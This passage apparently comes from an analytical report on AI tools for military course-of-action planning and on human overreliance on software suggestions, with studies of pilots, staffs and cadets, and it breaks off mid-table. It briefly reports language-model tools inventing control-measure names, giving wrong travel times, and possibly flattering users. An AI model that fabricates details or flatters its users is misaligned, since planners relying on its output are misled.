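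A simulation can test only the parts of a plan that it represents. If an officer wants to send infantry across a river at a mill, but the simulation's map treats the river as impassable there, the simulated crossing will fail and the officer will learn nothing about whether the idea is good.

Surdu set ambitious targets. In the first phase, the software was to analyse three options for each side in under 30 minutes. By the end of the third phase, it was to do this in three minutes. He warned that getting software to work out a commander's plan from a collection of symbols was still a major hurdle.

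Development of the drawing interface continued after the programme ended. Shephard Media's *DARPA draws upon Adapx for C2 solution* reports that Adapx later received a $1.8 million contract to put its speech and sketch tools into battle command systems. Adapx's interface became a product called Sketch-Thru-Plan. A planner can draw a point on the map while saying "hostile mechanized infantry platoon", and the right symbol appears. Army and Marine Corps experimental organisations adopted it, and the Marines used it to plan exercises.

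### Changing the limits and solving again

A solver is a program that searches a set of possible plans for those that stay within certain limits, and often for the one that scores best. The operator changes the limits or the scoring and runs the search again, rather than drawing a plan.

Suppose the solver in the bridge problem gives each plan a penalty equal to its duration in hours plus w times its expected casualties, and recommends the plan with the lowest penalty. The weight w represents how many hours the commander would give up to avoid one casualty. Going by the south bridge takes 5 hours and costs 20 casualties. Repairing the north bridge first takes 9 hours and costs 5. The penalties are

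South bridge: 5 + 20w
Repair: 9 + 5w

and they are equal when w = 4/15, or about 0.27. With w at 0.1 the solver recommends the south bridge, and with w at 0.5 it recommends the repair. An officer who disagrees with the recommendation because it is too costly in lives can therefore get a different plan by changing one number.

No value of w will produce the mill crossing, because the mill is not in the solver's list of crossing points. If the officer forbids the south bridge and rules out the repair, the solver will report that no plan exists. The officer can get the mill plan only if the software lets users add a crossing point.

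*Workshop on Mixed-Initiative Planning and Scheduling* (Ferguson, Hayes and Sullivan, 2005) collects papers on tools that divide planning between a person and a solver. In one of them, Kirkpatrick, Dilkina and Havens explain why users need to be able to add their own requirements. Designers may forget a requirement until a solution violates it, and operators often notice that one is missing only when they see such a plan. Some requirements are also too specific to be worth programming in advance.

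In the same collection, Hayes, Larson and Ravinder describe Weasel, which generates possible enemy courses of action. An intelligence analyst enters the enemy's mission and units, the routes through the terrain, and the places where a defender is likely to stand. The analyst then switches three assumptions about enemy behaviour on or off, such as whether the enemy will defend every route. Weasel lists every arrangement of enemy units that fits these inputs, and the analyst can drag units to new positions. In one worked example, Weasel listed six arrangements.

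An analyst helping with the bridge problem could enter the mill as a route and switch off the assumption that the enemy defends every route. Weasel would then include enemy arrangements that leave the mill unguarded. The operations officer could compare the lists produced with and without that assumption to see how much the plan relies on the enemy not knowing about the shallow water.

Weasel also has fixed rules, for instance that the leading enemy unit on a route must be there to defend or delay. Analysts can read these rules but cannot change them. Hayes, Larson and Ravinder considered unlocking some of them, but worried that users would introduce errors by accident. Keeping the rules locked prevents such errors, but an analyst who has good evidence that the enemy is breaking one cannot put that evidence into the search. Weasel also searches only for likely enemy plans, so the analyst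 has to think of the unlikely but dangerous ones without its help.

Christopher Miller's Playbook, also in the collection, plans missions for unmanned aircraft. Miller lists five kinds of instruction that a person can give to a subordinate or a machine. For the crossing, they might be:

- a goal: hold the town by noon
- a full or partial plan: cross the river, then attack from the north
- something to avoid: keep the main force off the south bridge
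- something to include: cross at the mill
- a priority: saving lives matters more than saving an hour

The mission-planning prototype accepted two of these: full or partial plans, and things to include. The operator chose a type of mission, such as shutting down an airfield, and supplied the target, the home base and two meeting points. The operator could then add details or leave the rest to the software. As few as five selections were enough to get a complete plan for several aircraft. If the target was too far for the available fuel, the software was meant to report that it could not find a workable plan.

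Playbook's users could vary a standard airfield attack in great detail, but they could not define a type of mission that its makers had not thought of. Miller says the design allowed for new mission types in principle, but had not yet tested whether Playbook improved users' performance.

### Revising a generated plan in conversation

Operators have to work through menus and settings to use a solver, but they can give a language model instructions in ordinary sentences. The commander gives COA-GPT, the Army's experimental planning tool, the objective, a description of the terrain and a list of friendly and enemy units. The model returns several courses of action, each with a name, a purpose and a picture of the planned movements. The commander chooses one and types comments, and the model rewrites the plan. Goecks and Waytowich say a draft takes seconds and a final version takes a few minutes.

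The researchers tested COA-GPT in a version of the computer game *StarCraft II* adapted to resemble a land battle. Sixteen friendly units had to cross a river by any of four bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective. The enemy units followed simple scripts, mostly moving to fixed defensive positions and firing at anything in range. For each version of COA-GPT, they generated five plans and simulated each one ten times.

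To keep the comparison consistent, the researchers used the same two scripted comments every time instead of live feedback from a commander. In the first, both friendly aviation units were to attack the enemy's aviation unit. In the second, only the scout was to go to one named bridge, and the remaining ground forces were to split into two groups and advance on the enemy's artillery. Average scores rose after the comments, and the best version scored within 3.4 percent of a human expert who played the same scenario 15 times.

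The second comment is almost a plan in itself. The improvement shows that the model could apply good corrections, but not that officers reading an unfamiliar plan would think of them.

COA-GPT also lost more friendly units on average than the other methods, including the human expert. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this was because it gave each unit a single order at the start, while the expert could redirect units throughout the battle. The scoring partly hides these losses, because plans that few commanders would consider equal can get the same score. A plan gained 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost 10 for each friendly unit lost or each retreat over a bridge. If all 16 units cross, a plan that destroys 17 enemy units and loses 12 friendly ones scores 210 (160 + 170 − 120), and so does a plan that destroys 9 and loses 4 (160 + 90 − 40).

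Gallitelli, an Italian Army major, uses COA-GPT as a case study in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (2025) and warns against relying too heavily on numbers of this kind. He points to the Vietnam War, when American units exaggerated enemy deaths because their superiors treated the count as a measure of progress.

An operator can type anything into COA-GPT, but the plan can contain only orders the software can execute. In the test version, a unit could be ordered only to move to a point and fight anything on the way, or to attack a particular enemy unit. In the bridge problem, the officer could ask for a feint at the south bridge, and the model could describe one in its written summary. But the company's order would still have to be one of those two, and either could send it into a real attack. There was also no order to wait for dark, build a bridge or cross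 when the enemy's reserve moved. The officer would have to check the individual orders as well as the summary.

These restrictions come from the game, and a tool with more available orders could carry out more of what the operator typed. The test also used versions of GPT-4, which current models have long surpassed. A better model would probably write better plans, but it still could not issue orders the software doesn't support.

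Later designs check plans more thoroughly before the commander sees them. *IFPV* (2026) describes a system in which several language-model agents turn a commander's intent into candidate plans and a simulated opponent tests them. Compared with a language model that planned in a single step, the system raised mission success by 19.4 percent and cut the average cost of the operation by 41.7 percent. The comparison did not measure what a commander's corrections would add. In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) propose a design that covers the planning process from mission analysis to the choice of a plan. They note that few complete systems have been publicly evaluated because of secrecy and commercial restrictions.

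### Planning by hand and drafting by machine

During a 2026 exercise at the Army's Joint Readiness Training Center at Fort Polk, Louisiana, a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division did not leave the main idea of its plan to the software. Captains Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie, who served on the brigade's staff during the exercise, describe the method in an article for the Modern War Institute.

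The staff first used an AI tool to search the division's order for tasks, restrictions and deadlines, and within an hour they sent the battalions a warning order, which gives subordinate units early notice of a mission. A second tool drafted the mission analysis for the staff to correct. The plans officer then built the course of action by hand at the map with the commander and the operations officer, without asking the software for options.

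In the twelfth hour of planning, the plans officer put on a headset and talked through the whole operation for about 20 minutes, covering the routes, objectives, firing positions and possible changes of plan. The intelligence and fires officers added details, and software transcribed everything they said. Thirty minutes later, an AI tool had turned the transcript into a draft brigade order in the Army's standard format. AI also drafted timelines and tables for coordinating the units.

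The brigade produced three complete orders in this way, each in about 23 hours. Under Army practice, a headquarters uses no more than a third of the available time and leaves the rest to its subordinate units, so a 23-hour process fits an operation that starts at least 69 hours after the mission arrives. The captains say that most brigades at the training centre are considerably slower, but they give no figures. The speaking and drafting took less than an hour of the 23, whereas the captains say that the old way of turning a spoken concept into written orders takes hours.

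Across the planning cycle, the staff found wrong unit names and phase lines (map lines that commanders use to coordinate movement) in reversed positions. The software also invented plausible names for control measures that were not in the original order, and some of its travel times were wrong by 30 to 60 minutes. The captains credit the section chiefs, who refused to treat the output as correct until they had checked it. They do not say how many errors there were or how long the checking took, and they could report only the errors that somebody noticed.

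In the bridge problem, the officer could explain the mill crossing in a few minutes and have software draft a short change to the existing order. The spoken account can include the feint and the condition about the enemy's reserve, because the draft only needs to describe them clearly to the units involved. But if the engineers' travel time is wrong by an hour, the infantry could be alone on the far bank for an extra hour. The transcript would also miss anything the officer showed by pointing at the map, so if the officer says "they cross here", somebody has to make sure the draft names the right place.

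Drafting software puts a plan into the correct format without testing whether the plan is any good. In the Fort Polk method, AI also influenced the plan before the planners turned to the map, because AI tools had already extracted the tasks and drafted the mission analysis on which the plan was based.

The captains tell units to rehearse planning without the tools, because the exercise ran on a reliable, unclassified network that an enemy would try to disrupt. They would also bar AI from writing the commander's intent or choosing the decisive part of an operation unless a person explicitly validates the result.

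### Having software question the plan

The Fort Polk brigade also used AI to look for weaknesses. Its executive officer, who runs the staff, had a tool generate pointed questions and took them to a coordination meeting for the staff to answer. One question was what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through 30 minutes early.

Luke Herrington, who teaches at the Army's School of Advanced Military Studies, has written a prompt that includes the user's own idea. He introduces it as "Here's What I Think" (HWIT) in RealClearWire's *Stimulating Creativity in Human-Machine Teams* (2026). He worries that planners who simply ask a language model for a plan will get a conventional one that an enemy with a similar model could predict.

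The user fills in the template in this order:

1. Task: what the model should eventually produce.
2. Context: the background, the audience and any restrictions.
3. Here's what I think: the user's own ideas, which may be guesses or unusual details.
4. Questions: an instruction to restate those ideas in different words and ask a chosen number of questions that would improve them.
5. Other instructions, if wanted: for example, to identify weak assumptions or offer a chosen number of alternatives.
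6. Output: the form of the final product, with an order not to produce it until the user has answered every question.

For the mill crossing, the officer would enter the idea of wading across at night behind a feint and ask the model for, say, five questions. Useful questions might include how the infantry will evacuate their wounded before the floating bridge opens, or whether rain upstream could raise the river before dawn. If the officer cannot answer the question about rain, a patrol or a weather forecaster can look into it. Once the officer has answered all five, the model can draft the plan with the answers included.

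The officer can express almost anything this way, including doubts and half-formed ideas that would not fit into a sketching tool or a solver. But the model has no independent information about the river. If the officer wrongly types that the water is knee-deep, the model may build a polished plan on that error.

Herrington acknowledges several other limits. The template does not stop a model from inventing facts or flattering the user, and the model will not challenge the user's biases unless asked. Someone who writes "I don't know" in the space for ideas and puts no thought into the questions that follow will get little from the template. A tired officer can also delete the part of the prompt that requires the user to think first. Herrington used the method while preparing his article but reports no trial with planners.

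Older work based the criticism on rules from human experts. *A Knowledge Acquisition Tool for Course of Action Analysis* (Barker, Blythe and colleagues, 2003) describes SHAKEN, in which military experts entered their knowledge of what makes a plan strong or weak. The software used that knowledge and simulation to assess new plans. An officer could in principle trace such a criticism to the rule behind it, which is harder with a language model's question. But a rule-based critic cannot help with a problem that its experts did not cover. Barker and colleagues left an operational version to future work.

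### How the methods compare

Operators can combine these methods, as the Fort Polk staff did with drafting and questioning. The times in the table show what each method involves, but they can't be used to compare speed because they come from different tasks. Experiments are needed to find out whether any of the methods makes people less likely to settle for the software's first suggestion.

| Method | Time | Skill the operator needs | Who originates the idea |
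|---|---|---|---|
| Sketch and test | About four hours of training in the Army test, then planning reportedly three to five times faster than by hand | Drawing a whole plan and checking a long schedule or simulation | The planner, with details from the software |
| Change the limits and solve again | As few as five selections for a standard air mission | Knowing which limit or priority to change, and noticing what the solver leaves out | The software, within limits that the operator sets |
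| Revise in conversation | Seconds for a draft and a few minutes with comments | Finding flaws in a fluent plan and stating the correction exactly | The software at first, then the operator through comments |
| Plan by hand, draft by machine | About 50 minutes to speak and draft the order, within a process of about 23 hours | Full planning skill and careful checking | The commander and staff |
| Have software question the plan | The time it takes to answer the questions, on top of other planning | Having a starting idea and judging which questions matter | The operator, unless the operator also asks for alternatives |

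## Do these tools loosen the hold of the computer's suggestions?

A plan-building tool lets operators go beyond the option list, but they may still return to the computer's first suggestion after using it. Some pilots did this in the experiment closest to this question, an early study by Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*. The 30 airline pilots in the study replanned flights around storms with a route optimiser, a program that searches for the shortest path within set limits.

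### Thirty pilots and four storms

The pilots had flown an average of 9,300 hours for commercial airlines. The researchers assigned ten of them at random to each of three versions of the software:

- Sketching only: the pilot drew a route by clicking on navigation points on a map, and the computer worked out the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes.
- Sketching and constraints: the pilot could also set a limit on turbulence and rain, and ask the computer for the shortest route within it.
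- Both tools and an automatic suggestion: as soon as the problem opened, the computer displayed a route that avoided all forecast turbulence and rain. The pilot could accept it, change the limits or draw something else.

Every pilot worked through the same four problems in the same order. The table shows how many pilots in each group of ten ended up choosing the route the computer suggested. The sketching-only pilots never saw a suggestion, so their column shows how many drew such a route themselves.

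| Problem | The computer's route | Sketching only | Sketching and constraints | Both tools and automatic suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | Reasonable | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Case 2 | Good | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Case 3 | Poor | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Case 4 | Reasonable | 5 | 5 | 7 |

The important case here is Case 3, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio. The optimiser suggested going east, through a gap between two severe thunderstorms. It treated the forecast as certain, so it counted the gap as safe. But summer storms in Texas are volatile and these two could have merged, so flying west of them was the better choice.

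Four of the ten pilots who saw the automatic suggestion took the poor eastern route, although they had the same sketching tool as everyone else. Nine of these ten worked out routes in more than one direction, compared with five of the sketching-only pilots and three of those with the constraints tool. At least three of the four who went east had therefore examined an alternative in detail.

### Why looking at alternatives was not enough

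One pilot in the automatic group compared the suggested eastern route with the original flight plan before he checked the weather. He then sketched a western route but rejected it because the forecast showed moderate turbulence along its last third. That left the eastern route, which he accepted, though he said afterwards that he would have preferred to go west.

Another pilot used the constraints tool to ask for a route with no turbulence or rain, and the computer suggested the same eastern route. He too sketched a western route and found turbulence on it, but he raised the altitude of the affected leg and kept the western route.

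Layton and colleagues saw the first pilot's pattern in several members of the automatic group. These pilots rejected an alternative on a single criterion, without comparing the two routes on everything that mattered, and fell back on the suggestion because they had no other alternative. They showed no sign of considering what would happen on the eastern route if the forecast was wrong. Most first drafts of a route have some flaw, so an operator who discards each draft at the first flaw instead of repairing it will keep returning to the suggestion, however good the drawing tool is.

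Sketching seems to have helped because the pilots had to choose their route one leg at a time. In Case 1, they reached a junction where they could turn towards their destination or stay further north. They zoomed in to decide, saw how close the shorter leg came to the forecast storm, and began to consider that the storm might move. Six of the ten took a wider route. Most pilots in the other groups looked at the computer's route on a map of the whole country, where it appeared to clear the storm. The researchers had not predicted this difference. They admit that, like those pilots, they overlooked the uncertainty in the forecast when they designed Case 1.

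Layton and colleagues consider "overreliance" too shallow an explanation because the display and the drawing task affected which facts the pilots looked at, and the pilots then reasoned from those facts. Planning a route one leg at a time could also mislead them. In Case 3, one pilot who had only the sketching tool kept choosing the next point that looked farther from the nearest storm, and so drew the poor eastern route without any suggestion from the computer. He later said the western route was clearly better.

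### What sketching cost

In Case 2, pilots could go north or south of a line of storms. The southern storm looked smaller, but the route past it had headwinds. Four of the ten sketching-only pilots went south, which used about 3 percent more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three sketching-only pilots never opened the wind map.

The drawbacks of sketching alone could be larger when the weather was complicated. In Case 3, one pilot who only sketched flew around the eastern side of the storms and burned 24 percent more fuel than the western route required. Two others each made six attempts at a route before settling on one, and a planner with a deadline may not have time for that many.

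If going north in Case 2 and avoiding the eastern route in Case 3 count as good choices, the sketching-only group made 15 good choices out of 20 and each of the other groups made 16. By that count, sketching did not improve choices overall. But a flight that arrives eight minutes late is a much less serious problem than one caught between two merging thunderstorms.

Whether sketching is worthwhile also depends on how often the software is wrong. Compared with the automatic group, sketching-only pilots took the slower route 40 percentage points more often when the suggestion was good, and the dangerous route 30 points less often when it was poor. If those rates held over 1,000 problems and 97 percent of the suggestions were good, sketching would cause 388 slower flights and prevent 9 dangerous ones, a ratio of about 43 to 1. If only 70 percent were good, the ratio would be about 3 to 1. The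 rates come from two storms and groups of ten pilots, so this calculation is only an illustration.

The groups were too small to settle the main question. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, Smith, McCoy and colleagues say that in Case 3 one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan, but the counts were four pilots and one. If five of the 20 pilots in the sketching-only and automatic groups would have chosen the eastern route with either version, random assignment would still have put at least four of them in the automatic group about 15 percent of the time.

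The evidence is stronger that pilots tend to choose a route the computer supplies. In Case 1, 18 of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer chose it, while only two of the ten who had to draw their own arrived at the same one. Chance would produce differences that large between the groups fewer than four times in 1,000. The route was reasonable, though, so those pilots were not wrong to choose it.

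The study also had no group that drew a route first and then saw the computer's suggestion, a sequence that matters for military planning. The pilots who only sketched received no suggestion, so their results cannot show whether drawing a plan first helps people reject a poor recommendation.

Layton, McCoy and colleagues (1993), in *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, describe an identical experiment with 27 airline dispatchers. Dispatchers plan and monitor flights from the ground, so their work is closer to a staff planner's than pilots' work is. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, concluded from both experiments that a suggestion early in a person's own evaluation of a problem can significantly affect how they assess the situation and judge the alternatives. The second experiment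 extends the evidence to another profession, but it used the same software and the same storms.

Layton and colleagues proposed that the computer display the best route in each direction, so that the user has to compare them. This resembles the rule in military doctrine that courses of action must differ from one another. The researchers warned that users might then fixate on the displayed routes and miss a better one.

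### Supporting a pilot's reasoning without recommending an answer

In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) tested whether software could help pilots work towards a decision instead of presenting one for them to check. They had 32 professional pilots from four German airlines each fly three simulated flights that could not reach their destinations. A tablet showed a map and a table of nearby airports with their runways, weather, flying times and remaining fuel. The software had four versions, and a different group of eight pilots used each one.

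The third flight was heading for Hamburg when a power failure closed the airport. The software favoured Hanover, which is the usual alternative and had slightly better weather than the other options. Its data did not show that many other flights bound for Hamburg would also divert there and fill the airport. The researchers had told the pilots that the AI used only the information in the table.

| Version | In normal flight | In an emergency | Chose Hanover without considering traffic |
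|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | No display | Plain table | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | No display | Table with up to three recommended airports | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous hints | Table with possible problems highlighted | Highlights adjusted to the emergency, no recommendation | 4 of 8 |
| Hints, then recommendations | Table with possible problems highlighted | Table with up to three recommended airports | 3 of 8 |

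Only the increase from one pilot to six was statistically significant. The results therefore support the view that recommendations can stop pilots from thinking about what the software leaves out, but they do not show that hints solve the problem. Even the gap between six and three would arise by chance about 16 percent of the time in groups of this size. Pilots who asked what their airline preferred also had another reason to consider Hanover, because they were told that Hanover, Berlin and Düsseldorf were all acceptable.

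As in the storm experiment, considering other options was not enough. All eight pilots in the recommendations group looked at airports they had thought of or asked about themselves, and six still chose Hanover. None of the five who also worked from the recommended airports thought of the traffic, but two of the three who set the recommendations aside did. The numbers are tiny, but they suggest that it matters whether people begin with their own view of the problem or with the computer's answer.

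The hints also influenced the pilots. The software marked slightly wet runways in red, including Berlin's. Pilots who saw the plain table dismissed the wet runways as harmless or did not mention them. Many who saw the red marks also judged the runways safe, but found the colour hard to ignore. A planning tool that never ranks courses of action could similarly steer a staff away from one by colouring it red for a minor fault.

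Pilots who received recommendations could also edit the criteria behind them, much as a planner changes a solver's limits. Some relaxed or removed criteria until the software recommended the airport they already preferred, then took the result as confirmation, although it was weak evidence because their own changes had produced it. One pilot could not get the software to recommend his choice and thought further about it, which is a better use of the feature.

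After an engine failure on the first flight, pilots with any of the three AI versions decided between 85 and 119 seconds faster on average than those with the plain table, but pilots with recommendations alone were no faster than those with hints alone. On the second flight, a passenger had a heart attack over the Atlantic. Pilots who had seen hints beforehand and then received recommendations decided 82 seconds faster than those who received only recommendations. The statistical evidence for that difference is weak, but the difference is plausible because several pilots had used the hints to work out in advance that they should go to Casablanca in an urgent emergency, so the recommendation only confirmed their plan.

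Preparation helped less when the emergency differed from what the pilots had prepared for. Before Hamburg closed, most had been thinking about where to land quickly, but after it closed they needed a convenient airport and had plenty of time to find one. A military staff that had prepared only for a blocked road would face a similar problem if its fuel supply failed instead.

Seventeen pilots liked recommendations or wanted them added, and eleven rejected them or found them unhelpful. Thirty of the 32 pilots most valued the quick overview of information, which even the version without AI provided. The tests used one pilot at a time, but airliners fly with two. A second pilot might have thought of the traffic or agreed with the first.

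### Criticising the operator's plan

Software can also look for faults in a person's own plan instead of making recommendations. A report from DRDC Valcartier, a Canadian defence research centre, calls such programs critics. It describes them as suitable for open-ended work where nobody could program in all the relevant knowledge, or where users want to keep the decision for themselves, and military planning fits both descriptions.

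In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995) tested a critic with medical technologists who had to identify antibodies in blood samples. Across four cases, the group that worked with the critic made significantly fewer misdiagnoses than the group that had no decision support.

This is good evidence that criticism can help trained people with a difficult task, but no group received a recommendation instead, so it does not show that criticism works better than a recommendation. Antibody identification also has a correct answer and established checks, whereas experts may disagree about whether a brigade should accept more risk on its left flank.

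A critiquing tool does not offer a finished alternative like the one the storm pilots fell back on. If it flags a fault in the mill crossing from the bridge problem, the officer still has to fix the plan or think of another. But an officer may read too much into the absence of criticism. If the tool has no data on the river's depth, it will not flag the crossing as too deep, and a tired officer could take that as approval.

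### Deciding before the software does

Operators could also form a view before they see any suggestion. This order is meant to reduce anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay close to a number or proposal they have already seen. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports an experiment in which people saw a misleading number either before or after background information, then made an estimate. On average, those who saw the number first moved about half the distance from it towards the true value, compared with about two-thirds for those who saw it afterwards. The experiment did not involve AI advice.

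*First Impressions* (2026) found a similar effect with AI summaries of customer reviews. The summaries influenced people's ratings more when they appeared before the reviews than after them. The reviews had the same influence in either position. However, these were shopping decisions, which people did not have to justify to a superior as military operators may have to.

Forming a view first reduces the influence of a suggestion but doesn't remove it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, both on their own and with an AI estimate. With the expert's own estimate held constant, a 10-point rise in the AI's estimate raised the final answer by 4.4 points, compared with 5.5 points for the same rise in the expert's own estimate. The AI's estimate influenced the experts whether it would improve or worsen their answers, and its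 influence appeared to be stronger under time pressure.

An expert who estimates 40 can compromise with a computer's estimate of 60 by choosing 50. Plans are harder to combine, since sending half the brigade over the south bridge and half across at the mill might be worse than sending all of it by either route. An officer who tries to combine their own plan with the computer's could therefore do more damage than a pathologist who averages two estimates.

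In *Thinking Twice*, Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026) tested whether it matters when people get help, using two well-known brain teasers that tempt people into a wrong first answer. They divided 130 people into three groups. One had no help, one could consult ChatGPT from the start, and one was invited to answer alone first and then again with ChatGPT available. Average scores were 33 percent without help, 49 percent with help from the start and 67 percent for those invited to answer alone first.

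ChatGPT's replies were always correct, so the experiment tested whether people would accept good advice, not whether they would reject bad advice. The 39 people who answered first scored only 38 percent on that attempt. They then used 52 prompts in total, whereas the 41 people who had help from the start used 26. Committing to an answer seems to have made them more interested in checking it. Their higher final score therefore came with more use of ChatGPT, and an operator who consults flawed software more often could be worse off.

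Answering first also has drawbacks. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier methods of this kind reduced overreliance but that users disliked them, partly because they had no support while making their first decision. A staff may also need hours to draft a course of action, while a person can answer a brain teaser in a minute or two. If the first draft uses up the planning time, the staff won't be able to compare it with the computer's suggestion.

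Even so, some of the pilots whom Zhang and colleagues tested suggested that the software withhold its recommendations until they had made their own decision. One compared this to good cockpit practice, in which the captain should let the first officer speak first, because first officers tend to agree once a captain has named a preferred airport. Several pilots suggested a less demanding version, in which they would only set their own criteria before seeing recommendations. A planning staff could likewise write down the commander's priorities and one rough idea before opening the option list.

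### When a whole staff uses the same model

The experiments on order concern individuals, but a planning staff is a group, and a group benefits when its members think of different things. Suppose that five planners each have a 20 percent chance of thinking of the mill crossing, independently of one another. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.

Now suppose that all five planners start from the same language model's draft, which has a 40 percent chance of including the crossing, and that none of them looks beyond it. Each planner is twice as likely to have the idea, but the chance that at least one of them has it falls from 67 to 40 percent. Real planners would not follow a draft so completely, so the loss would be smaller.

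Recent research suggests this concern is realistic. *IDEAFix* (2026) compared solutions that different language models produced for the same creative tasks. The models tended to produce similar ideas, even across companies, and heavily emphasized digital technology. More elaborate prompts made individual ideas more novel, but the ideas still resembled one another. The paper also cites Doshi and Hauser (2024), who found that generative AI made individuals' writing more creative but less diverse as a whole. If these results carry over to military planning, a staff will gain little variety by asking three companies' models for a plan instead of one.

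*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) argues that groups should protect their pool of independently generated solutions, which early agreement destroys. It compares widespread reliance on one family of models to everyone having the same very persuasive neighbour. It also cites research in which groups solved problems better when their subgroups were only partly connected. A headquarters might apply this by having two planning cells work separately before they compare ideas. But the writers in the study worked alone, so it does not show how staff would behave when they argue, inspire one another or defer to a senior officer.

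Researchers are still examining the extent of the problem. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) re-evaluates the evidence that models give similar answers to open-ended questions, and *Seeing the Hivemind* (2026) proposes a way of interacting with models to counteract that similarity. None of this research used military plans, for which terrain, equipment and doctrine already limit the number of sensible answers. A measure of variety can also give high scores to ideas that are different but useless.

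People sometimes make better decisions when an AI system narrows their options. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,600 people played a game about controlling wildfires. Players who chose from a smaller set of actions selected by an AI agent did about 30 percent better than people playing alone and more than 2 percent better than the AI agent alone. The researchers designed the system to control how much choice players had and used an algorithm to find the best amount.

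The wildfire result is a serious objection to any rule that operators should always see more options or start from nothing. But the game's rules fixed the possible actions in advance, so no player could know of an action missing from the software. In the bridge problem, the operations officer knows of such an action, and a tool that limited the choice to mapped crossings would exclude it.

### What military planners have reported

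It is unclear whether anyone has run a controlled test of these questions with military planners. The Army's Fort Leavenworth trial compared eight officers' planning with and without software, but the officers drew the main plan themselves and had no recommendation to resist. The brigade at Fort Polk also devised its own course of action, and nobody compared it with a similar staff that started from a machine's proposal. In *Decision Support Systems for Route Planning*, Frame, Armstrong and Schlessman studied the kind of software that recommends courses of action to military analysts, but their participants dispatched delivery trucks in a simulation.

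The Marine Corps Command and Staff College gave some of its students a language-model tool in four planning exercises during the 2024–25 academic year. Chapa and Cantu, a teacher and a graduate of the college, describe the results in *Human-Machine Planning* (2025), drawing on surveys and the vendor's usage data. Students used the tool most during mission analysis, early in the process, and less when developing and comparing courses of action. Those who kept using it reported better answers in the later steps. Chapa and Cantu suggest that these students had persisted long enough to learn how to use it.

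The tool appears to have had little influence on these planners. They often settled questions by asking one another instead of the model. In the final exercise, the staffs were larger and many officers worked in their own specialities, so they saw less need for the model and tended to find its answers redundant. Many others were keen at first but grew frustrated when they could not get a useful product from it.

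Officers were more willing to use the tool on subjects they knew less about. An Army artillery officer said he was much more eager to consult it when the exercise made him a logistics or information planner. A novice has more to learn from a general answer than an expert does, but is also less able to notice when the answer is wrong. Errors in mission analysis carry over into the courses of action, so the students' light use of the tool in later steps doesn't mean it had little influence on their plans.

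Chapa and Cantu worry mainly that staffs will neglect AI. They recommend prompt templates, training and fixed points in the process where teams must bring in the model's output. They also suggest that planners compare their own analysis with the model's, which would preserve an independent first view if the planners finished their analysis before looking. A checkpoint at the start of mission analysis could instead let the model's output shape that first view. The exercises do not show which timing is better, because they had no control group and the college did not judge the tool by the quality of the plans.

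In *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, Denzel (2026) draws on his experience as a Marine Corps planner at the headquarters of U.S. Forces Japan to describe a different danger. Language models can quickly produce plans that are orderly, balanced and easy to defend. He argues that this polish can hide that nobody has decided which objective matters most or which risk to accept. He says he has seen staffs treat a coherent AI recommendation as a substitute for a decision.

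In the bridge problem, a well-written order might promise artillery support to both the infantry at the mill and the company making the feint, even if there are only enough guns for one of them. The commander would then have to choose, but an officer could edit every sentence without noticing that the choice is missing, especially if each paragraph makes sense by itself. Human staffs write evasive plans too, as Denzel acknowledges, but writing one used to take enough work that planners had to spend time on the difficult issues.

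His own staff made use of this weakness. The headquarters has to manage military readiness, the alliance with Japan, policy and diplomacy, often at the same time. The planners used Maven, which gave them access to a Claude model, and another service, Ask Sage, to generate several descriptions of the command's purpose. Each description was plausible but made one role fit by subordinating or distorting another. The planners looked at where each one failed and concluded that no single description would work. They advised the commander to accept three separate roles, each with its own missions.

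Here the planners rejected every option the software produced, and the options helped them see why. This worked because they could generate alternatives with little effort and treated each one as something to test. The storm pilots also looked at alternatives, but several tested only their own route, not the computer's. Denzel's account comes from a participant and does not compare his staff with one that worked on the same problem without AI, so it is unclear whether the planners would have reached the same conclusion anyway.

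## Do military users reject bad advice and accept good advice?

Fears that soldiers will defer to AI rest mostly on research with civilians. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) gave right and wrong advice to 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets followed wrong advice about half as often as the public. It is less clear whether they judged the advice better, or whether their education explains the difference.

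### Friend or enemy

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. A guide showed them which wing taper, wing tips and tail to look for. They began with five untimed practice rounds and learned after each one whether they were right.

Participants then completed ten test rounds, with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In the five easier rounds, they could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer. In the five harder rounds, one of the three features could be completely hidden, so they could not always check it.

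After the participant's first answer, a supposed team member offered an opinion, and the participant could keep the answer or change it. Three things about this adviser varied at random:

- It was an AI algorithm or a human analyst.
- It had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still going through them.
- Its advice was right or wrong.

These make eight conditions. In the ninth, participants received no advice, and their first answer was final. The advice was wrong as often as it was right, even when it came from an adviser that had been extensively tested.

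The cadets took part in May 2025. All were taking a compulsory international relations course, whose director emailed invitations to 529 students and offered a tiny amount of course credit for taking part. The results for the general public came from a 2022 survey in nine countries, from which Kahn and colleagues selected people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

To count errors, the researchers used only the easier rounds with AI advice, because participants could check those answers for themselves.

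| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice answers that were right | 77% | 52% |
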